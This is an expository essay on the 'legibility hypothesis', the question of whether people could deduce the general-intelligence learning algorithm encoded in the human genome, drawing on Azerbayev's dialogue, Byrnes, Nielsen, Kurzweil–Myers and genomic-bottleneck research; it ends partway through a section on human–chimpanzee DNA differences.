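# The legibility hypothesis: whether people can work out the general-intelligence algorithm in the human genome

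## The hypothesis and the dispute it was meant to explain

The legibility hypothesis is the claim that the human genome's algorithm for general intelligence is "legible enough" for a person to work out and rebuild. The quotation and the name come from *A Dialogue on AGI* (26 April 2022), a short essay by the machine-learning researcher Zhangir Azerbayev.

The essay concerns a disagreement among AI researchers over how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. Some think AGI requires a deep conceptual breakthrough about the nature of intelligence. Others expect it to come from scaled learning, which means training large neural networks on more data with more computing power. Azerbayev proposed that the two camps really disagree about whether people could work out the design for intelligence in the human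 genome. The first camp thinks they could, and the second thinks they almost certainly could not.

The hypothesis is about what DNA contributes to general intelligence. People are the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and each person grows from a single cell that lacks it. An adult's ability to learn algebra, for example, comes from some mixture of DNA, the surroundings in which the body and brain develop, and learning itself.

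### Genomes, algorithms and neural networks

*Genome*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), defines a genome as the entire set of DNA instructions in a cell. DNA is a long molecule made of four chemical units, abbreviated A, C, G and T, whose order carries information much as the order of letters does in a word. The human genome has about 3 billion of these letters, and nearly every cell in the body has a full copy. According to NHGRI, it includes an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 genes, the stretches that carry instructions for making proteins. Proteins make up tissues and carry signals between cells. The route from genome to intelligence is therefore indirect, and no stretch of DNA contains instructions for how to reason. Cells read genes to make proteins, the proteins help to shape neurons and their connections, and the brain that grows this way then learns.

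The Human Genome Project finished a very high-quality version of the human genome sequence in April 2003, and anyone can look it up in public databases. The hypothesis is about whether people can understand the part that matters for intelligence. The genome's length is a poor guide to how hard that will be, since the Japanese flower *Paris japonica* has a genome about fifty times as long as the human one.

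An algorithm is a finite sequence of exact instructions for solving a class of problems. Long division, for example, works for any pair of whole numbers with a nonzero divisor, and it works the same way on paper as on a chip. The genome's algorithm interests AI researchers because algorithms don't depend on the material that runs them, so a procedure that first ran on neurons could in principle run on a computer.

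The procedure they have in mind is mainly a learning algorithm, a fixed way for a brain or machine to change itself in response to experience. Learned content is the knowledge and skill that the algorithm builds up. A child who grows up in Lisbon learns Portuguese, but the same child would have learned Japanese in Osaka, so neither vocabulary can be in the DNA. How much other knowledge the DNA supplies is a harder question, which comes up early in the dialogue.

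The same distinction is easier to see in neural networks, the programs behind today's leading AI systems. A network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another through connections, each with a strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed the network examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, whereas in ordinary software engineering they write out instructions for the task.

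The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and the training program measures the error, that is, how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. For each weight, the program then works out a slope: how much the error would rise or fall, per unit of change, if that weight were a tiny bit larger. Finally it moves every weight a small step against its slope:

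new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose that raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is 2, so with a step size of 0.01 the program lowers that weight by 0.02. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way at the same time, then repeats the process with fresh examples. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares the error to a hilly landscape in which each step leads downhill, towards a place where the average error is low. According to the paper, a typical system at that time might have had hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples. Developers now begin with pre-training, which takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. They then refine the result in post-training, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones.

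People devised the update rule, which fits on one line, but nobody chose the finished weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. Much of the argument about legibility is over which of these the relevant part of the genome resembles. There is real hope of deducing that part if it is like the update rule, a compact procedure that somebody could write down. If it is more like the trained weights, the product of an enormous search by trial and selection, having the genome's full sequence may help very little.

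### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term storage of new information. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that Hassabis's definition leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. It is more favorable to definitions based on learning, because these suggest measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

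The legibility hypothesis is about whatever algorithm underlies human abilities, however general those turn out to be, so the objection that humans are not truly general does little to weaken it. Humans are also the natural standard to use.

The looseness of the term matters more for the dispute about routes. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) explains that generality and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accordingly dates AGI to the arrival of those early models. Others date it to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared then that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*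 (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. If they are right, scaled learning produced AGI without anyone deciphering the genome, but whether people could have deciphered it would still be an open question.

### Gottfried and Edmund

*A Dialogue on AGI* opens with two creatures perched on the shoulders of every AI researcher, one the voice of reason and the other a charlatan. Azerbayev doesn't say which is which. Gottfried believes that AGI requires a conceptual breakthrough beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Edmund accepts that some marginal technical breakthroughs are still to come, but he thinks the surest path is scaling up large networks with gradient-based learning.

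Gottfried complains that neural networks need millions of examples, while a child can recognise a giraffe after seeing one photograph, and he concludes that current theory is missing something basic. Edmund answers that the comparison is unfair, because the network starts as a blank slate while the child starts with DNA shaped by millions of years of evolution. Gottfried accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the end product is in the genome and researchers can reconstruct it without retracing evolution's steps. Edmund agrees that this is possible in principle, but says that nothing in evolution favoured designs that humans would find easy to understand, and that understanding this one might require concepts entirely alien to them. He thinks it would be better to build machines that discover the algorithm for themselves. Gottfried then points out that a single programmer was able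 to write the Python interpreter, which is a complex program. Edmund replies that being able to build a complex program doesn't show that people can decipher one they find. He thinks the better question is how likely people are to understand and reproduce an arbitrary program of a given complexity, and he thinks the chance is low. He adds that physicists are still struggling with the theory of everything, even though they expect it to have a neat mathematical form.

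By this point Edmund and Gottfried agree that evolution needed a long search to produce general intelligence and that the result is in the DNA. They still disagree about how likely people are to deduce a functional equivalent of the genome's algorithm, meaning an algorithm that may work differently but gives the same abilities. Edmund puts the chance at perhaps 1%, and Gottfried at perhaps 95%. Each says that his view of how to create AGI depends on his estimate, which makes the hypothesis the crux of their disagreement in Azerbayev's telling.

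In odds, Gottfried's 95% is 19 to 1 in favour, and Edmund's 1% is 99 to 1 against. By Bayes' rule, Edmund would reach Gottfried's estimate only after seeing evidence 1,881 (19 × 99) times as probable if people can deduce the algorithm as it would be if they cannot. Very few single findings are that decisive. The wording of the two estimates, if anything, widens the gap slightly, because Gottfried's is for deducing the algorithm "from first principles", while Edmund's covers any kind of deduction, including one that relies heavily on studying the brain.

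The essay gives no calculation for either figure. The 95% rests on one example of successful engineering, and the 1% rests on an intuition about arbitrary programs and one unsolved problem in physics. I would not treat either number as a forecast, and nothing in the essay suggests that Azerbayev meant them as survey results for real researchers. They illustrate how far apart two people can be on this question while sharing most of the relevant facts.

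Gottfried's opening complaint has persisted beyond the models of 2022. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. He expects that such a system would be much more compact than a human being, and would learn and reason much better despite having read far less.

### An earlier form of the question

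Twelve years before the dialogue, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) suggested in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that many disputes about the future of AI stem at least partly from different estimates of one quantity, which they called "the intelligibility of intelligence". It is high if simple principles of wide scope, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence, and low if such algorithms can only be a collection of special-case solutions. They were interested in it for forecasting, because they expected it to affect how suddenly human-level AI would arrive.

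Salamon and colleagues cite John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, for the first view. By their account, McCarthy thought it could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects" to reach human-level AI, and that the conceptual breakthroughs would come before the project. They take this to mean that a compact theory, something like special relativity, could capture the critical aspects of human-level intelligence, and that engineers could then apply it. Other versions of the remark also circulate. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978, leaves out the order of events, and presents it as McCarthy's resigned admission of how far off the goal was. I think the two readings are compatible, because even a compact theory could take a long time to discover.

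They cite the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby for the opposite view. Cosmides and Tooby argued in 1994 that human intelligence is a "swiss army knife" of solutions to particular problems in the ancestral environment. If that is right, there is no single simple structure to find, and AI would advance by accumulating techniques domain by domain.

The word "efficient" matters in the 2010 definition because simple general-purpose learning algorithms are already known. They require infinite computing power, so nobody can run them. Salamon and colleagues note that these algorithms can be written in under 100 lines of Python and that, in the limit of endless data, they predict any source at least as well as any other computable predictor. The open question is whether anything similarly simple and general works on realistic hardware.

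The three authors looked for signs of how much new design each gain in intelligence had needed. If intelligence is highly intelligible, evolution might produce a cleverer animal just by adding more copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits of a fixed design. If it is a heap of special cases, adding copies should not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will generate the numbers in the second half. As evidence for intelligibility, they cited studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species. As evidence against it, they cited the uneven profile of human skill, which is strong in ancestral tasks such as navigation and weak in novel ones such as long mental arithmetic. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility and was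 still "extremely preliminary".

The brain-size evidence does not distinguish Gottfried's view from Edmund's very well. If a simple principle underlies intelligence, Gottfried should expect intelligence to grow as more of the same material is added. Edmund expects the same of large neural networks, but denies that people could work out what such a system has found.

The legibility hypothesis also has a different subject. Salamon and colleagues asked about efficient algorithms for general intelligence of any origin, whereas the hypothesis, as Azerbayev worded it, is about the one in human DNA. A tidy design might exist that never evolved. Intelligence would then be intelligible in the 2010 sense even if the genome's algorithm were too tangled to understand. In that case the hypothesis as worded would be false, but Gottfried could still win on the percentages, because a tidy design with the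 same abilities would count as a functional equivalent.

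## What would count as deducing the algorithm

Gottfried and Edmund end by giving odds on a "functional equivalent" of the genome's algorithm, but their earlier remarks fit at least four different projects. Researchers could try to read the design for intelligence from the DNA sequence, recover it by studying brains, work out from first principles an algorithm that gives the same abilities, or understand everything the brain does, down to each cell. These projects differ so much in difficulty that a sensible person could think one hopeless and another nearly certain to succeed.

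In *A Dialogue on AGI*, Gottfried first proposes to start with the DNA and "reconstruct the algorithm that's there". He then cites people's ability to build complex systems from first principles, which requires no DNA, as a reason to expect that scientists can "crack the 2GB human genome". Edmund asks how likely people are to work out an unfamiliar program and reproduce it, which sounds more like studying a brain. But his 1% estimate is for a functional equivalent, which somebody might invent without working out the original. Neither of them asks for a complete understanding of the brain, although Edmund's worry about alien concepts is easiest to believe if one is required.

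### Reading the sequence

Almost nobody defends trying to work out the brain's design from the genome sequence alone. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers, who argued publicly that year about how complex the brain is, agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining the brain. Kurzweil had brought up the genome only as evidence about how complex the design could be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks people will design a brain-like learning algorithm, but he also rules out getting to AGI by scrutinising the genome and figuring out what it does.

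DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A commenter on the essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* guesses that lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would not produce a lizard. Anyone decoding the sequence would therefore also have to model a great deal of chemistry, including which genes each kind of cell uses, how the proteins fold and how growing neurons connect to one another. Even if a computer did all of this perfectly, the researchers would have a simulated brain and would still need to find out how it learns, which is the problem neuroscientists already have with real brains.

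### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes likens the human genome to the code that engineers write to train an AI to play Pac-Man. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to running that code, the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained player, and evolution corresponds to the engineers.

Byrnes prefers this comparison to the more familiar one, in which evolution corresponds to gradient descent and the brain's algorithm to the trained model. Both are partly right, because the genome is the result of a long search and also the starting point for a learner. But his comparison can't show by itself that the genome's algorithm is legible. Engineers write training code for other engineers to read, with sensible names and separate parts, and as Edmund points out, evolution did not write the genome that way.

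The comparison does show that a legible program can produce something illegible. One example is microgpt, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Julio's *Demystifying AI* says was released on 12 February 2026. It trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind chatbots, in about 200 lines of Python. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the code that handles the text, defines the network, calculates slopes, updates the weights, and runs the loops that train the model and then generate new text, and that everything else is "just efficiency".

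Leaving out efficiency is a large omission, since nobody could train a leading model with such slow code. But the same point applies to a less toy-like program. In April 2024 Willison described Karpathy's llm.c, which trains GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in just over 1,000 lines of C. (It relies on CUDA, Nvidia's far longer software for running calculations on its chips.) The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights. A good programmer can learn what every line of the training code does, but can't tell from the code which weights store the capital of France.

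The philosopher Chirimuuta objects to calling neural networks literal black boxes because their builders know a lot about the internal structure, even though they often can't tell exactly how a network arrives at its answers. The same might be true of brains. A neuroscientist could discover how connections between neurons change with experience and still be unable to find a particular person's knowledge of algebra. On Byrnes's comparison, that wouldn't prevent people from building AGI, because a machine with the right learning algorithm could learn algebra for itself.

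In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) used a computer comparison for the opposite purpose. He wrote that a perfect emulator of an Intel processor does not come with the video game *Halo: Reach*. Someone has to supply the game separately, and researchers would have to reverse-engineer the brain's software as well as its hardware. How much this objection matters depends on where the brain's "software" comes from. If it is mostly learned, a machine can learn it as children do. If a lot of it arises while the brain grows, from interactions among cells that no one has worked out, the learning algorithm alone will not be enough. Myers had growth in mind as well as learning. He expected progress to require physiology, molecular biology, genetics and the study of development together, and he foresaw "a long hard slog" in all of them.

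### What nobody needs to decode

Some of what the genome supplies has nothing to do with general intelligence. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes borrows the programmers' term "business logic" for code that meets a specific practical requirement, such as tax software attaching a certain form if the customer lives in California. The genome must contain instructions of this kind too. Vomiting, for example, requires contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones, and nobody learns the combination by trial and error. An AGI doesn't need to vomit or get goosebumps, so its designers can ignore the instructions for both.

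Byrnes would also leave out most human social instincts, at least as far as intelligence is concerned. He notes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these instincts, yet understand science, language and other people well enough to carry out elaborate plans. But he thinks a learner that starts out knowing nothing needs a drive like curiosity, and probably something to direct its attention to human speech and activity, as newborns' attention seems to be drawn to faces and voices. He admits that he doesn't really know what else belongs on the list, which weakens any argument that the relevant part of the genome is small and tidy. Vomiting is easy to rule out because its purpose is obvious, but if some obscure brainstem circuit helps children learn language, people may discover that they need it only after leaving it out.

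Even so, the example removes any reason to require a complete understanding of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes wrote that understanding the brain well enough to build AGI is loosely like knowing how to train a convolutional network, a kind of neural network often used to recognise images. He compared understanding the brain fully to also being able to explain everything inside the trained network and all the physics of the chips it runs on. He doesn't expect people to understand the brain that fully until after AI has become superintelligent.

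### Designing a program and deciphering one

Gottfried's main evidence that people can decipher the genome is the Python interpreter, the program that reads instructions written in Python and carries them out. He puts its size at 1 megabyte. He reasons that if one programmer could manage that, the combined efforts of AI scientists should be enough for a 2-gigabyte genome, only a tiny part of which concerns intelligence.

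Edmund replies that building a program is different from deciphering one. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, decided what the language would do and how the interpreter would do it. He could divide the work into parts that he understood, test each one, and change the language if a feature proved too awkward. A person who receives a megabyte of unlabelled machine code, for a processor without a manual, has none of these freedoms and has to work out what the code does and how. Many programmers who could write a decent interpreter would make no progress on such a file.

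Edmund's preferred question is not much better, because it concerns an arbitrary program "drawn from the entire space of programs that complex". There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte files, and almost all of them are patternless strings that would do nothing useful on any computer. People would certainly fail to make sense of a typical one. The genome's algorithm is nothing like a random draw from these files, because it had to work and evolution had to be able to find it.

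Evolution may also favour simple designs, regardless of how well they work, because random mutation is more likely to hit upon short genetic instructions than long ones. SciTechDaily reports on a study that uses this idea to explain why so many molecular structures in living things are symmetrical. Iain Johnston of the University of Bergen, a co-author, compares the genetic instructions to telling a friend how to tile a floor in as few words as possible. "Put square tiles everywhere" is short and gives a very regular floor. A regular arrangement of proteins is very different from a learning algorithm, so the study hardly makes Gottfried's 95% reasonable. But it does mean that Edmund can't justify his 1% by imagining a program picked at random from all the possible ones.

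Explaining how a neural circuit works can be much harder than writing a program that does a similar job. Lobsters and other crustaceans have a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that produces rhythms for the stomach. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience according to which decades of work on the cluster, including a full map of its connections, have not completely explained how it works. He had not checked the underlying research himself. He points out that a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of Python.

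Byrnes generalises from such cases. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and why it helps, and write ordinary code that does the same job. In his view, the useful part of what the circuit achieves can't be hopelessly convoluted, though the biological mechanism may be. He is most confident of this for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and much less for the brainstem and hypothalamus. He suggests that an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case there would be no simple account of what it is for.

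This is the best case for Gottfried's optimism, and it rests on an intuition, as Byrnes acknowledges. The lobster example is also easier than human intelligence, because everyone could see that the circuit produced a rhythm, and programmers already knew how to produce rhythms. Byrnes answers that we also know what human intelligence can do, such as hold conversations and invent technology. That is enough to recognise success, but it gives a designer much less to go on than van Rossum had, because a list of things that people can learn to do doesn't specify how to learn them.

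So the Python example is better evidence than Edmund allows, since both of them finally ask for a functional equivalent. People may design a functional equivalent themselves, and they can choose a clear method over the one that evolved, even if their version is far bulkier. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* suggests that human designs usually fall short because they are too bulky. It argues that people can't build a working butterfly because a butterfly is too simple, meaning that it needs very little information for all that it does. But an AGI that took a thousand times as much code as the original would still be an AGI.

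### Aircraft, copied brains and transformers

Aircraft are the standard example of a functional equivalent. Byrnes notes that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't imitate evolution to get their design. He describes the usual engineering approach as a mixture of studying the animal, studying the general principles, using available tools, and trial and error. The development of flight therefore combined elements of brain-style reverse-engineering and work from first principles, and it didn't require a bird's DNA or a full account of the bird.

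Any claim that something is functionally equivalent to the genome's algorithm needs to list the purposes for which it is equivalent. An aeroplane, for example, is equivalent to a bird for only a few purposes, chiefly staying in the air and getting somewhere. It can't perch on a twig, find its own food or lay eggs. For the genome's algorithm, the obvious list is the range of intellectual work that people can learn, but it is disputed whether the list should include learning it as quickly as people do.

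Engineers could copy the brain's algorithm without deducing it. Byrnes mentions taking a snapshot of an adult brain and running it forward in time on a computer. The result would know what the original person knew, go on learning, and pass almost any test of ability. This may never be practical. Byrnes suspects that even a scan of every neuron and every connection would miss enough, especially in the brainstem, to change the person. Another commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* cites an expert workshop whose preferred levels of detail imply between 8,000 and 1 million terabytes of storage. If the copy did work, the engineers would have AGI, but they might have no more idea than before of how a brain learns, so the copy would be no evidence that the algorithm is legible.

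Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to classify. People wrote the training code and can explain each line of it. If training code corresponds to the genome, a transformer that reached AGI would seem to show that people had devised a legible equivalent of the genome's algorithm. Edmund's way of building AGI would then prove the legibility hypothesis, which he denies, and neither he nor Gottfried can have meant that.

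The puzzle arises partly because a trained model can do some learning of its own. A language model shown a few examples of an invented code can often continue the pattern, even though its weights stay fixed. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, an early large language model, was in this sense a learning algorithm found by an automated search, but he doubts that it was the right sort for AGI. If a future system's general ability to learn lies in its weights, then a search that people wrote will have found the algorithm, which is the approach Edmund recommends.

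People can also write a procedure without understanding why it works. Agüera y Arcas of Google, in Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, compares the present state of AI to the age of steam engines before physicists had worked out the fundamentals of heat. Engineers then could build an engine and describe all its parts, but they had no theory of how efficient an engine could possibly be. Gottfried wants that kind of theory, and a short training program that needs a warehouse of computers doesn't provide one.

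### Who has to do the deducing

In Azerbayev's wording, the hypothesis is that the algorithm is legible enough for "a human". Gottfried's example is a single programmer, but his conclusion is about the collective effort of AI scientists, and the two percentages are for "humans" in general. Whether the standard is one person or many makes a large difference. Airliners are intelligible even though no single engineer could design every part of one. If a research field can divide the algorithm into parts, with some people understanding each part and others understanding how the parts fit together, that should count as deducing it.

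The hypothesis also needs a time limit. If the limit were a thousand years, Gottfried might well be right about legibility and still wrong to wait for a conceptual breakthrough, because some other method would have produced AGI long before then. Byrnes acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the human brain to take centuries, but he has a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that people could understand the cortex well enough for AGI within a few decades.

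If an AI worked out the brain's learning algorithm and explained it in a way people could follow, Edmund would have been wrong to fear that the concepts are too alien for them. But people might still have been unable to find the explanation themselves, just as many students can follow a proof they could never have discovered. Gottfried needs people to find it, because he offers their insight as the way to reach AGI in the first place. If an AI could supply that insight, another route would already have led most of the way to AGI.

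Here, the legibility hypothesis means that a research field, given some decades, can deduce a functional equivalent of the learning algorithm that the human genome builds into the brain. This includes any inborn drives or knowledge the algorithm needs. The researchers may study any mix of brains, behaviour, DNA and mathematics. They may use AI as a tool, but they must make the central discovery themselves. They must be able to write the algorithm down and explain why it produces general learning. It must also enable a machine to learn the range of things people can learn, from roughly as much experience as people need. The researchers don't have to decode the genome letter by letter, imitate individual neurons or understand everything the machine learns.

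## How much information the genome can hold

The genome's length matters even if nobody has to decode it letter by letter, because it limits how complicated the inherited part of intelligence can be. Ray Kurzweil and others go further and argue that a genome this small must contain a design simple enough for people to understand. The calculations behind this argument are short, and most of the dispute is over what follows from them.

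### From letters to megabytes

A bit records one choice between two options. DNA has four letters, so two bits are enough for each: 00 for A, 01 for C, 10 for G and 11 for T. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and a byte is eight bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

That is slightly more than fits on a CD.

People also quote figures of 2 or 3 gigabytes. The genome takes up 3.1 gigabytes as a plain text file, which uses a whole byte for every letter, four times as much as necessary. Most cells have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which together take up 1.55 gigabytes at two bits per letter. Gottfried's 2 gigabytes may be that figure rounded up, though *A Dialogue on AGI* doesn't show the calculation. The second copy adds little information because the two are nearly identical, so a file need only list the places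 where they differ.

Most of the 775 megabytes seems to make no difference to survival or reproduction. Geneticists call a letter constrained if mutations there tend to do harm, so that natural selection removes them. They can find such letters by comparing species, since a letter that has stayed the same in many mammals for tens of millions of years probably does something. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which draws on 240 species, puts the constrained share at about 13%. Other comparisons have produced estimates of 5–6% and 10.7%.

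Another method uses the frequencies of genetic variants among living people to estimate roughly how many new mutations are harmful, since harmful mutations stay rarer than harmless ones. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, applied this method to noncoding DNA, the nearly all of the genome that lies outside the instructions for proteins. They estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of it. They also found that the 5% of noncoding letters most conserved among mammals account for less than a fifth of the harmful mutations. They think one likely reason is that some letters matter in humans and other primates but not in mammals generally.

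If the constrained share is between 5% and 13%, it comes to between 39 and 101 megabytes. This probably overstates the information, because some positions work equally well with either of two letters and so hold less than two bits. The estimate may also leave some information out. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of roundworms, suggests that some stretches of DNA tolerate any change of letter but not a change of length, for example because they keep a gene at the right distance from its switch. Studies that look only at single letters would miss these stretches. But the stretches add very little information, since recording that a spacer is 1,000 letters long takes only about 10 bits, compared with 2,000 bits for its letters.

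All these figures are for the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. Nobody knows what fraction the brain needs, let alone what fraction general intelligence needs.

### Too small to list the brain's connections

A human brain has on the order of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or synapses. Suppose that somebody wanted to list the wiring in full, by writing down for each synapse which neuron it leads to. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 37 successive halvings reduce 100 billion candidates to one. The list would therefore need

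10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

This is roughly 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold, and the list doesn't include the strengths of the connections. If only a tenth of the genome does anything, the ratio is about 6 million.

Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar calculation for the cortex alone and finds a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. The paper contrasts this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of every possible pair of those neurons has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold some 200 million bits, so it has ample room to list every connection. The human genome doesn't have room to list the brain's connections, so it can only supply rules for forming them.

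A rule can be far shorter than the wiring it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. But such rules mostly repeat the same small pattern, and it is hard to see how they could enable a spider to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules could produce a network that was good at a particular task before it had any experience.

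### An artificial genome

They used two neural networks for each task. The larger one, which stood for the brain, did the task, and the smaller one, which stood for the genome, generated the larger one's weights. Each neuron in the brain network had its own label, a string of zeros and ones. To set the weight of each connection, the researchers fed the labels of the two neurons it joined into the genome network, which output the weight. The procedure is loosely based on how growing neurons recognise partners by the molecules on their surfaces.

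The brain network began with random weights. The researchers trained it briefly on the task, then trained the genome network to reproduce the weights that resulted. The genome network was too small to memorise them all, so it could only produce an approximation, which became the starting point for the next round. They went through 500 rounds with the image tasks. In effect, they were trying to minimise

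error before any training + λ × size of the genome network

where λ (lambda) sets how many extra errors are acceptable in exchange for a smaller genome. In practice they chose a size and minimised the error for that size. Gradient descent did the work of both evolution and learning, and they don't present it as a realistic model of either.

The table gives some of their results for two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of colour pictures of things like cars and cats. Each has ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

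| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour pictures | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

For the digits, a genome network of 1,973 numbers generated a brain network of 636,010. Performance fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their overall distribution. On the video game BeamRider, initial play was nearly perfect even at about 3,500-fold compression.

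They had hoped that compression would also pick out features useful for other tasks, but the results were mixed. A network that started with compressed knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digit task was too simple to require general knowledge of images. Compressed knowledge of the colour pictures helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, while using 92 times fewer values. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which handles simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes through the training images, against 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

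Compression also seemed to discourage odd solutions. In a simulation where a cheetah-like figure has to run, uncompressed networks often learned to make it tumble along on its head or slide on its back. Networks that started from a compressed genome made it run normally. They also adapted faster than direct copies of the uncompressed networks when the researchers raised gravity by half. The compression was only 4.9-fold.

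The experiment shows that a small genome can supply a surprising amount of inborn skill, but it is less informative about the algorithm Gottfried wants to find. The compression ratios are in the hundreds or low thousands, far short of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because the length of the labels does too, but they haven't tried anything close to the size of a brain. More importantly, their artificial genome contained no learning algorithm, so they supplied gradient descent from outside. On the colour pictures, starting from the compressed genome gave the network a lead but didn't make it learn faster afterwards. They suggest evolving the learning rules along with the wiring in future work. An automated search produced the 1,973 numbers, so people may not be able to explain them even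 though there are so few.

### From a small genome to a simple algorithm

Kurzweil's version of the argument is the best known. Myers quotes the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* to attack it. Kurzweil starts with 3 billion pairs of letters, or about 800 million bytes. He says lossless compression reduces this to 50 million bytes, and he assigns half of those to the brain. He equates that half with a million lines of code, at 25 bytes per line. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

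The compression step doesn't work as Kurzweil describes it. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), Yoo, Rhie and colleagues found that detectable repeats make up 53–58% of ape genomes, excluding the sex chromosomes. Even deleting every repeat would leave well over 300 megabytes. But Kurzweil could have reached 50 megabytes by discarding the letters that aren't under selection, which leaves between 39 and 101 megabytes. The brain's share, put at one half, is a guess.

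Michael Nielsen reaches a smaller number by a different method in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He starts with the 125 million letters at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ, which hold 250 million bits. Like Kurzweil, he assigns half to the brain, though he says this is only for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or 30 times the length of the King James Bible. Nielsen writes that perhaps no single person could ever understand all of it, but a group of specialists might.

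The physicist David Deutsch also compares humans with chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he argues that humans have a kind of intelligence that apes lack altogether, so the information for achieving it must lie in the "relatively tiny number of differences" between human and chimpanzee DNA.

Nielsen is more cautious than his calculation might suggest. He doesn't believe anyone will write an intelligent program in a thousand lines or fewer. He favours looking for a simple algorithm mainly because he thinks optimists discover more than pessimists, even when the pessimists are closer to the truth. Edmund could accept that reason for doing the research without raising his 1%.

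### How different chimpanzees are

Published figures for the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA range from about 1% to 15%, mainly because researchers count in different ways. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, illustrates this with a 60-letter sequence. The human version has one changed letter and a stretch of nine extra letters. Counting each mutation once gives two differences, or 3.3%, while counting each letter separately gives ten, or 16.7%.

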